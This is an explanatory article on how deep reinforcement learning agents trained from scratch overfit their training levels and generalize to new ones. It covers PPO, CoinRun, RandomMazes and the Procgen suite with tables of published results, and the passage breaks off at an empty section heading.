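# How deep reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch generalize to new game levels

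## Training levels, test levels and the generalization gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network decides what the agent does. By 2015, such agents had reached human-level scores on many Atari video games after starting with no knowledge of any game. A few years later, several groups showed that these agents can master the levels they practise on and still fail on new levels of the same game, a shortfall called the generalization gap. Researchers measured it most thoroughly between 2018 and 2021, above all in the platform game CoinRun and in Procgen, a suite of sixteen games. They are still building tests for it, such as *KAGE-Bench* (2026), which covers one part of the problem, generalization to scenes that look different.

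### How reward changes a policy

An agent plays in episodes, which usually run from the start of a level until the agent finishes it, dies or runs out of time. At each step the agent receives an observation (mostly the pixels of the screen), picks an action, and may collect some reward. The return is the total reward of one episode. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Training changes the weights of the network that computes the policy.

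The agents discussed here are *tabula rasa*, or "blank slate". *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) uses the phrase for the most common approach in the field, training a randomly initialized network from scratch. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this practice on Atari games to DQN, the deep Q-network that made those games a standard test. A tabula rasa agent starts with no knowledge of doors or ladders and learns about them only through play and reward in its training game.

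Most of the later experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds. The agent plays for a while with its current policy and records what it saw, did and earned. A second learned function, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come from each situation, and PPO uses it to estimate the advantage $\hat{A}$ of every action taken: how much better or worse things went than expected. PPO then adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. The danger is a huge change on the strength of one batch of play. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes the average of

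$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where "clip" holds $r$ between the two limits. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy jumped with probability 0.20 at the edge of a pit. If jumping went well, the objective favours raising that probability to 0.24 and gives nothing for going further. If it went badly, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.16. PPO also corrects the value function, the agent plays again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats for millions of steps.

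PPO optimizes the agent's return only on the levels it trains on. If memorizing those levels yields as much return as learning how the game works, both satisfy the objective equally well.

### Seeds, levels and a formula

Procedural generation means creating levels with a program. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote a generator for a simple version of *The Legend of Zelda*. It lays out a maze, removes some of the walls at random, drops the player on a random empty tile, and then places the key, the exit and the enemies far from the player. A starting number, called the seed, determines the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Experimenters can therefore train an agent on levels from one list of seeds and use different seeds to test it on levels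 it hasn't practised on.

The formal definition comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Let $p$ be the distribution from which the generator draws seeds, let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the seeds of the training levels, and let $R(\pi, c)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on the level with seed $c$. When the training levels are a finite sample from the generator and the test covers everything it can produce, the gap is

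$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, c_i)\ -\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

that is, average return on the sample minus average return on the whole distribution. Nobody can play every level, so experimenters estimate the average over the distribution from a large batch of fresh seeds. They test zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training on the new levels. The survey's own formula is more general and allows test levels from some other source, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real building. With a single generator the new levels are on average no harder than the old ones, which rules out one boring explanation of a drop.

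An invented example shows how a gap can arise. A generator makes rooms with an exit on either the left or the right wall, each equally often, and a floor that is red or grey, independent of the exit's position. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10, and touching the wrong wall ends the episode with no reward. An agent trains on four rooms, and by chance the exit is on the left in the one red room and on the right in the three grey ones. The policy "left on red, right on grey" earns 10 in all four rooms, but it finds the exit in only half of all the rooms the generator can make, so it averages 5 and its gap is 10 − 5 = 5. A policy that looks for the exit also earns 10 in training, and its gap is zero. Training return is the same for both policies, but adding training rooms can distinguish them because the colour rule is less likely to fit every room. The probability that it does is 1 in 16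 for four random rooms and about one in a million for twenty.

### Four failures that all pass for narrowness

Critics often call these agents narrow, and the word runs together at least four things that can go wrong.

An agent trained on fifty mazes may get lost in a new one. The generalization gap measures this kind of failure on new levels of the same game.

An agent that solves every maze may be useless at *Pong*. This failure on a different game is unsurprising, because the rules, objects and goal have all changed and an agent trained from scratch had no way to learn the new ones. Researchers on transfer between games have mostly asked the less demanding question of whether practice on one game speeds up learning another. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) list several studies that found this benefit on Atari, but they describe the gains as typically fairly small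 and suspect that the games are too different from each other for large ones.

A network trained on many games at once may play one of them worse than a network trained only on that game. This is called negative transfer.

A network that learns *Pong* and then trains only on *Breakout* may lose its skill at *Pong*. This is called catastrophic forgetting and has its own literature, including the recent *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

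Playing new levels of a game, playing new games and learning many games at once are different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. An agent trained on unlimited levels of a single game can close its generalization gap completely and still be unable to play any other game. A network could also learn dozens of games together without loss of performance and still fail on new levels of each. Justesen and colleagues noted that IMPALA, a system that trained a single network on multiple games, was tested on those same games, so the network might have stored a separate behaviour for each.

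### Why Atari scores could not reveal the gap

For years the standard test was the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator for Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on that same game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) says that DQN achieved its human-level results on a large set of deterministic games. The agent always started in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same outcome (*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017), so it hardly needed to use the screen. An algorithm called Brute ignored the screen entirely and searched for good sequences of button presses. According to *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), Brute at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

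The usual remedy was to add noise. With "sticky actions", the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. Other researchers began each episode with a random number of idle steps, or from the middle of a game that a human had started. This noise defeats Brute, whose memorized sequence fails after one deviation, but the agent is still tested on the game it trained on. The training and test sets in the formula are therefore identical, and as Kirk and colleagues note, the gap is then always zero, whatever the agent has learned. A high Atari score could reflect real skill or a good memory for particular screens, and the protocol could not distinguish between them.

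### Three studies from 2018

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test on small grid mazes. Each maze held two objects worth +1 each, two worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode, so the best possible return was always 2.1. An agent that took 200 steps without reaching the key lost a point. The easiest variant was an empty 9 × 9 room, and the hardest was a 13 × 13 grid full of tunnels. The agents learned with A3C, an older algorithm related to PPO, on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training levels. During training, a separate process kept testing the current network on other seeds, and nothing from these tests was used for learning.

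They also ran a harder version in which a coin toss, fixed by each training maze's seed, decided whether each object kept its reward or had the sign reversed. A diamond might be good in maze 17 and bad in maze 18 but look the same in both, so an agent can score well only by memorizing the mazes. The table gives average returns in the empty-room variant for agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images).

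| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Coin-toss rewards: training | Coin-toss rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every group had a perfect training score, but test returns ranged from very poor to perfect. The groups differed only in the number of training levels. The coin-toss columns show that these fairly small networks could memorize arbitrary rewards for a thousand mazes almost without error. The figures are averages over the best three of twenty runs, so they don't describe a typical run. But the runs were selected by training score, so there is no obvious reason to think the selection biased the test results in either direction. Harder mazes needed more training levels. In the tunnel variant,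 it took over 1,000 before training and test scores came close.

Sticky actions and random starting points, the remedies used in Atari, worked poorly in these mazes. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested overfitted agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, the scores stayed high. A sticky action pushed one agent, trained on ten mazes, off its route, but it corrected itself and still collected every object. In an unseen maze, the same agent collected one nearby object and then never left the corner. It could recover from small deviations in mazes it had memorized, so sticky actions did not reveal its overfitting. Random starting points also left average scores high, although this agent failed when it started from a different spot in a training maze. Using either kind of noise during training improved test scores somewhat, but serious overfitting remained.

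Justesen and colleagues used four more complicated games and trained with A2C, another close relative of PPO. Unlike Zhang's group, they had five human-designed levels per game as well as generated ones. In their *Zelda* game, an agent trained only on the first human-designed level scored 6.97 there, out of a possible 8. On three of the other four, it scored below the random floor, the return that uniformly random actions earn on the same levels, so what it had learned hurt its performance there. On the fifth level, for example, it averaged −0.58, against 0.18 for random play. Training on the first four human-designed levels instead of just one raised the score on the fifth to 1.91, still far below 8.

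To address this, they generated a new level for every episode. After 100 million steps on the hardest setting, the *Zelda* agents averaged 4.38 out of 6.87 on unseen generated levels, but only between −0.29 and 2.49, out of 8 or 10, on the human-designed levels. In a game modelled on *Frogger*, agents learned nothing at a fixed high difficulty. When the generator began with easy levels and raised the difficulty by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each win and lowered it after each loss, agents won 57% of unseen generated levels at the top setting. They won none of the human-designed levels, one of which has a river on the starting row, a layout the generator never produced. In *Solarfox*, a gem-collecting game, agents scored similarly on both kinds of level, though that result rests on a single training run. A claim that an agent generalizes to new levels therefore applies to levels from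 a particular generator, and the agent may still fail on levels from elsewhere.

Nichol and colleagues, at OpenAI, complained that researchers in the field tended to "train on the test set". They used 58 levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and reserved 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reused scenery and objects from the training levels in new layouts. The agent could practise on each test level for a million steps, about 18 hours of game time, so the test was not zero-shot. Its score was the average over that practice, which favoured fast learners. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

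PPO with no earlier training averaged 1,489 on the test levels. A script that ignored the screen, ran right with occasional jumps, and replayed whatever had worked best averaged 1,904. PPO that first trained on all 47 training levels together reached 3,128, so some of what it learned carried over. This was the best transfer result, but it was only modestly ahead of the best agent that learned each test level from scratch, a descendant of DQN that scored 2,749. Four human players averaged 7,438 after two hours on the training levels and with one hour per test level. During joint training, zero-shot performance on the test levels, measured before any practice on them, hardly rose after the first few million steps, although training continued for hundreds of millions. After about 50 million steps, further progress on the training levels stopped improving performance on the test levels even with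 practice.

*Sonic* has a limited number of levels, so Nichol's group could not test the effect of training on 500 or 5,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggled to generalize from so few levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure. CoinRun is also a game of running and jumping, but its levels are created by a generator instead of human designers.

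## How many levels an agent needs: the CoinRun experiments

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun so that they could vary the number of training levels from a hundred to as many as an agent has time to play. They were at OpenAI, which released the game in December 2018. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one of them kills the character. The episode ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or has used up 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward and always has the same value, so results for CoinRun are simply percentages of levels solved. (Because the coin never changes place, agents trained this way can run straight past one that an experimenter has moved.)

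The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Justesen's group had raised the difficulty as their agents improved. Cobbe's group considered this but decided against it for simplicity, so their agents meet easy and hard levels in the same proportions throughout training.

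The agent sees a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels with the character in the centre. A still image doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which the agent must know to time its jumps. Cobbe's group painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one showing horizontal velocity and the other vertical. They also tried showing the agent several recent frames, and using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Both methods worked, but agents generalized better with the painted squares. Cobbe and colleagues left the squares out when they later included CoinRun in Procgen. They say this made the game significantly harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

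### Nine training sets

The main experiment used nine agents. Eight had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new random seed in every episode, so its supply of levels was effectively unlimited. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million steps. Each round of PPO collected 256 steps from each of 256 parallel copies of the game, or 65,536 steps in total, so training took about 3,900 rounds. Cobbe's group repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets and tested each final agent zero-shot over 10,000 episodes.

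The discount factor $\gamma$ had to suit the length of the levels. PPO multiplies future reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay, and an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a coin 500 steps away still counts for $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$ of its value. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, the coin would count for less than 0.01 of its value, and the agent would have almost no incentive to move towards it.

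OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the blog post that announced the game, reports that episodes averaged 100 steps and that the ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels, once each. If the other agents also played about 2 million episodes, the one with 100 levels played each level some 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. (The post's phrase, "thousands to millions of times", is too high for these figures.) Even 125 attempts give an agent plenty of opportunity to memorize a level. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion, so accidental overlap between training and test levels is no concern. Around five of the ninth agent's 10,000 test episodes would use a level it had already seen.

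The choice of test levels matters more. In the first version of the paper, all the test levels had the highest difficulty, because Cobbe's group wanted a test that separated good agents from mediocre ones. The group's published code also tests agents only on levels of the highest difficulty. The table gives the percentage of levels solved under that test, with differences computed before rounding.

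| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: hard test | Difference | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: hard test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 69.0 | 99.4 | 30.4 | 69.0 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 99.2 | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 56.3 | 97.7 | 66.4 | 31.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 | 19.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 39.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 | 10.5 |
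| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 27.8 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 4.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 3.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 19.0 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 13.7 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 2.6 |

Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN are the two networks that Cobbe's group compared, the first small and the second deeper.

These differences are larger than the generalization gap as defined earlier, because the training scores cover all three difficulties and the test scores cover only the hardest. The bottom row gives an idea of how much larger. Agents in that row hardly ever meet the same level twice, so they cannot have memorized their training levels, and their generalization gap is essentially zero. Nature-CNN still scores 13.7 points lower on the test because the test levels are harder.

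In a revision of July 2019, Cobbe and colleagues tested on levels of every difficulty, which gives a proper gap:

| Network | Training levels | Training | Test, all difficulties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA-CNN | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| Nature-CNN | 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| Nature-CNN | 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.6 |

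The two sets of figures are consistent. An agent that solves 87.2% of hard levels and all of the easier ones would solve 95.7% overall, close to the 95.9% for IMPALA-CNN at 4,000 levels. By the same arithmetic, the IMPALA-CNN agents with 100 training levels must have solved about 85% of the unseen easier levels, compared with 30% of the hard ones. Some of what they learned therefore carried over to new levels, enough to solve most of the short ones with few obstacles.

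Cobbe's group concluded that Nature-CNN agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. This was surprising at the time, since *Sonic* had offered 47 training levels and Justesen's human-designed sets only a handful. With IMPALA-CNN, the gap between training and test performance nearly disappears by 4,000 levels.

The gap between training and test scores can also shrink because an agent does worse on its training levels. Nature-CNN's gap shrank partly because its training score fell from 99.5% with 100 levels to 89.2% with 16,000. It could no longer memorize its levels and had not learned to play well enough to make up for that. Its gap at 16,000 levels is slightly smaller than IMPALA-CNN's at 4,000, but it scores about eight points lower on new levels.

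### What the deeper network changes

Nature-CNN, the network from the DQN work on Atari, has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out local patterns. IMPALA-CNN has fifteen. It also has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output and make deep networks easier to train. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count about 626,000 adjustable weights in IMPALA-CNN for images of this size.

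The two networks tie when trained on 100 levels. They solve 30.4% and 30.5% of the hard test levels, and the averages vary by two or three points between repetitions. Cobbe's group wrote that IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, does better at test time across all training sets, but this result is an exception. Both networks can memorize 100 levels almost perfectly, so that may be too few for the deeper one to show any advantage.

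With 500 or more training levels, IMPALA-CNN generalizes much better than Nature-CNN. IMPALA-CNN solves 54.8% of the hard test levels after training on 500, while Nature-CNN needs 4,000 to reach 50.6%. With 2,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN scores 78.7%, slightly above the 77.2% that Nature-CNN reaches with about 2 million. The number of levels an agent needs in CoinRun therefore depends on its network, and a figure such as 4,000 is meaningful only for a specific one.

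Some of IMPALA-CNN's advantage may come from faster learning rather than better generalization. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, and when every level is new, IMPALA-CNN learns much faster. Nature-CNN solves only 90.9% of its training levels even with an unlimited supply, which overfitting can't explain. Cobbe's group regarded learning speed on unlimited levels as a reasonable proxy for generalization, but warned that some changes, such as well-chosen training settings, may speed up learning without making the agent any better on new levels. They therefore preferred to train on a fixed set and test on new levels. They proposed 500 CoinRun levels as a standard training set and used it for their own tests of regularization. On this set the two networks have almost the same training score (97.9% and 99.2%) but are 18 points apart on the hard test, so at least here they differ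 mostly in generalization.

Cobbe's group also tried an even larger network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels (filters per layer). It performed better still, but they found that networks beyond that size gave diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

A network's structure matters as well as its size. IMPALA-CNN ends its image processing by flattening the last set of feature maps into one long list, so the next layer has a separate weight for each feature at each position on the screen. That layer contains about 84% of the network's weights. Trumpp and colleagues realized it might be larger than necessary when a programming mistake cut it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. They then replaced the flattening with an average over each feature map, which discards most of the information about where on the screen a feature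 is. On the easy setting of the Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game, this hardly changed scores on training levels but raised scores on new ones. Across the suite, their largest network had 35% fewer weights than IMPALA-CNN and scored 17% higher on unseen levels. They suspect that being less sensitive to an object's exact position helps the network, since the improvement was largest in games where the view does not follow the player.

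### Mazes that the agent cannot see whole

The current screen in CoinRun contains most of what the agent needs, including velocity, which is painted on the image. Cobbe's group built two more games in which much of what the agent needs is missing from the current screen. For both games, they added an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that can store information over many steps, to IMPALA-CNN.

The first, RandomMazes, generates square mazes with sides 3 to 25 cells long. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it, about an eighth of the largest maze, and has 500 steps to find the goal. To search efficiently, it has to remember where it has been.

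RandomMazes required far more training levels than CoinRun. Cobbe's group again tested agents only on hard levels at first, in this case mazes with sides longer than 20 cells. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of them and 37.0% of the hard test mazes. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99.2% and 67.1%. The revised version tested agents on mazes of all sizes, and those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 87.5%, 11.7 points below their training score. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN had a gap of only 1.8 points with a quarter as many levels. The gap in RandomMazes nearly closed at around 128,000 mazes, where agents solved 99.1% of the training mazes and 96.4% of the hard test mazes, close to the 97.8% they reached with an unlimited supply.

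RandomMazes differs from CoinRun in several ways, including the game and the network, so memory may not be the cause of this. Cobbe's group were unsure how well suited LSTMs are to the task. They found that agents with LSTMs get close to optimal play given enough levels and training time. The network can therefore represent a good policy, but it learns a different one when trained on fewer levels.

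The Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese and normally sees the whole maze, provides better evidence on memory. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid the walls and the cheese from view and trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. An agent with memory can bump into a few walls, use the bumps to identify which of the 128 mazes it is in, and then follow the route it has learned for that maze, but it has no learned route for a new maze.

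Memory doesn't always do harm, however. Zisselman's group also trained agents with memory on 200 ordinary Maze levels, rewarding them for reaching positions unlike those they had already visited in the episode instead of for finding the cheese. These agents explored new mazes almost as well as their training mazes, with a gap of 1.7%. Agents trained to find the cheese on the same number of levels had a gap of 38.8%, and giving them memory made their performance worse. Zisselman's group suggest that thorough exploration is harder to memorize than a route to the cheese because it is more varied. If that is right, memory is a problem mainly when the agent can use it to recognize a training level and recall the solution. The number of levels an agent needs would then depend on what it is rewarded for, even within a single game.

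### When more levels raise the training score

The second additional game, CoinRun-Platforms, has several coins scattered over the platforms of a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. Because this is much harder than CoinRun, Cobbe's group trained for 2 billion steps instead of 256 million. The game has no difficulty settings, so training and test levels come from the same distribution and the difference between the scores is a true gap. The table gives average points per level over three repetitions.

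| Training levels | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

The test score rises with the number of training levels, as expected. The training score falls from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4, then climbs to 16.0. The averages at the lowest point and at the end vary by less than half a point between repetitions, so the fall and recovery are unlikely to be due to chance.

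The initial fall in training score is familiar from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. Larger sets of examples are harder to memorize, so accuracy on the training examples usually goes down as their number goes up. The later rise is surprising because the agent gets much less practice on each level. In 2 billion steps, an agent with 1,600 levels can play each at least 1,250 times. An agent with 409,600 levels may play each only about five times, yet it scores almost five points higher on its training levels.

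Cobbe's group attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The generator makes some levels much easier than others, although nobody has sorted them by difficulty. An agent with many levels is more likely to learn skills that work across levels, because learning a separate routine for each one is no longer practical. It can then generalize from the training levels it has learned to those it has not, which raises its score on the training set as a whole.

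This happens less in supervised learning because the training data include the answers, so a network can learn from even a hard photograph from the start. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the reward it collects. Suppose that the only coin in a level lies behind six jumps, and that an untrained agent makes each jump with probability 0.3. It gets the coin about once in 1,400 attempts ($0.3^6 \approx 0.0007$), and the other attempts give it no reward to learn from. If it has learned on easier levels to make such jumps nine times out of ten, it gets the coin in more than half of its attempts ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$) and can learn from the hard level too. An agent that has only memorized button presses for the easy levels doesn't have this advantage. This is why the number of levels matters even though a set of 400 contains roughly the same proportion of easy ones as a set of 400,000.

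The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. For instance, Cobbe's group did not train on equally large sets with the easy levels removed. Their later work gives the explanation some support. In many of the Procgen games, training scores rose with the number of levels. The group also trained PPO on a single hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, choosing levels on which random play almost never finds any reward. After 200 million steps the average return was 0 in all eight games, although PPO makes good progress in them when it trains on many different levels.

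More recently, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presented a mathematical theory of the effect for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each problem is a chain of steps, and only a correct final answer earns a reward. Beyond a certain length, the learning signal at the start of training is exponentially small, so the model learns almost nothing from long problems alone. In a mixture of lengths, each length becomes learnable once the model can handle slightly shorter ones, without anyone arranging the order. If the lengths are too far apart, progress stops for long periods and then resumes abruptly. Huang's group saw the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers with different numbers of digits. Their model already knows how to do each step and only has to learn to combine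 them, which gives it a big advantage over an agent trained from scratch. The theory therefore shows that learning can progress from easy to hard problems in this way, but does not establish whether it did in CoinRun-Platforms.

The CoinRun-Platforms agents were still learning after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off at about 20 only after some 6 billion steps. The table therefore shows how far each agent got in a fixed number of steps, and the agents with 1,600 levels might later have caught up on their own training levels.

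A similar rise appears in RandomMazes, though Cobbe's group discuss it only for CoinRun-Platforms. Agents trained on up to 4,000 mazes solved 92% to 94% of them, and agents trained on 8,000 or more solved over 98%. CoinRun itself shows hardly any rise. Nature-CNN's training score goes from 88.9% at 8,000 levels to 90.9% with an unlimited supply, while IMPALA-CNN's stays at about 98% throughout, which left it almost no room to improve.

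### No single threshold

With IMPALA-CNN as the image network in all three games, the gap shrank to about two points or less by 4,000 levels in CoinRun and by 1,600 in CoinRun-Platforms (where the unit is points of score), but this took around 128,000 levels in RandomMazes. A harder game therefore doesn't always need more levels. CoinRun-Platforms is much harder to learn than CoinRun, but its gap nearly disappeared with a number of training levels at which RandomMazes agents still failed in most of the large mazes.

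In CoinRun-Platforms, adding training levels keeps improving the agent's play long after the gap has nearly closed. With 6,400 levels, the gap is only 0.3 points, but training on unlimited levels raises the test score from 11.4 to 15.9, an improvement of 40%.

The learning method also matters. In an experiment modelled on this work, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an agent called Skipper, which plans ahead, with a baseline that does not. Both improved as the number of training tasks grew. The baseline could match Skipper only when it got a new task in every episode, which is seldom possible outside a simulator.

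OpenAI listed as a question for future research how the number of levels an agent needs relates to a game's complexity. Three games from one team, two of them variations on the same platformer, were too few to answer it.

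## The same measurement in sixteen games: Procgen

In December 2019, a year after CoinRun, OpenAI released Procgen, a suite of sixteen games, each with its own level generator. OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), said that CoinRun was only one game and probably not representative of all the challenges an agent must face. OpenAI kept CoinRun as the first game in the suite.

Every game gives the agent a 64 × 64 colour image and the same fifteen actions, so researchers can run one training program on all of them. Some actions do nothing in a particular game or duplicate each other, and Keshari (2026) counted between 4 and 11 actions per game with distinct effects in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* On a given level, the same actions always lead to the same result. All the variety comes from the generators, which choose the layout, the scenery and the position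 or timing of objects. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of each game's levels are solvable, but they don't guarantee it.

Each game has a hard and an easy setting. The names refer to the whole collection of levels that the generator can produce, and both collections contain levels of very different difficulty. Cobbe's group recommended a test of generalization for each setting:

| | Hard | Easy |
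|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Graphics-processor time per run | about 24 hours | about 3 hours |

After training, the agent plays levels drawn from everything the generator can produce, with no further training (zero-shot). Cobbe's group call the 200 million training steps an arbitrary number and say it follows the custom on Atari. They also proposed a test of sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given number of steps. The agent trains on unlimited levels in that test, so there is no generalization gap to measure. Except where noted, their results use PPO, IMPALA-CNN and the hard setting.

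### Four of the games

Procgen's CoinRun is the game from the earlier experiments without the velocity squares, which makes it harder. EnvPool, a current library of simulators that includes Procgen, still offers the squares as an option, off by default.

Maze, the game with the mouse and the cheese, generates its levels with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a wall around every cell and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, as in RandomMazes, but in Maze the agent normally sees the whole maze.

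Heist also takes place in a maze. The player has to steal a gem behind a network of locks in up to three colours. Each lock opens only with the key of the same colour. The gem is the only reward, so the agent may have to collect several keys in the right order before it earns anything.

StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooting game. Enemies fire directly at the player, clouds hide part of the view, and meteors block the way. The generator determines which enemies and obstacles appear and when. Unlike in Heist, an agent can do well by reacting to what is near it, and it collects reward throughout the level.

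Work by Justesen's group inspired two other games, Miner and Leaper. Leaper is a version of *Frogger*, with lanes of traffic followed by logs on a river.

### One scale for sixteen games

A return of 10 is perfect in CoinRun and poor in StarPilot. To average over games, Cobbe's group rescale each return $R$ with two constants for the game:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

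The lower constant, $R_{\min}$, comes from training a policy that could not see the screen. It is the return an agent can earn by choosing its button presses well without any information about the level. In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. The coin is worth 10, so a blind agent reaches it in about half of the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. An agent that solves 80% of the levels has a return of 8 and a normalized score of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. Normalized scores can be negative, because a random policy earns less than the blind one in most games, as Keshari found.

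The upper constant is the highest possible return in eleven of the games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist. For three others, Cobbe's group generated many levels and averaged the highest return possible on each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps, forty times the usual number, and judged that score to be very close to optimal.

A generalization gap is a difference between two returns, so $R_{\min}$ cancels out and normalizing only divides the gap by the width of the scale. A gap of one point becomes 0.2 in CoinRun and 0.03 in StarPilot, where the hard scale runs from 1.5 to 35.

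Cobbe's group intended the games to be similarly difficult, so that a few of them would not dominate the average. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the learning method DreamerV3, reports PPO's returns on all sixteen games after 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual training on the hard setting. It includes returns for the original PPO and for a second implementation that used the same settings across many benchmarks. The scores below are those returns, normalized with the constants for the hard setting.

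| Game | Blind policy | Maximum | Original PPO: return | Original PPO: normalized | Second PPO: return | Second PPO: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 0.5 | 13 | 10.5 | 0.80 | 9.4 | 0.71 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 0.59 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| StarPilot | 1.5 | 35 | 17.0 | 0.46 | 10.1 | 0.26 |
| Maze | 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.16 | 7.9 | 0.64 |
| Heist | 2 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 6.9 | 0.61 |

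With the original PPO, scores range from 0.80 in BossFight, where the player fights a large enemy spaceship, to almost zero in Heist. The second implementation does far better in Heist and Maze and worse in the other three. The two averages over all sixteen games are nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.43. The difficulty of a Procgen game therefore depends a good deal on the training settings, and an average over the suite can hide large differences between agents.

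### From 100 to 100,000 levels

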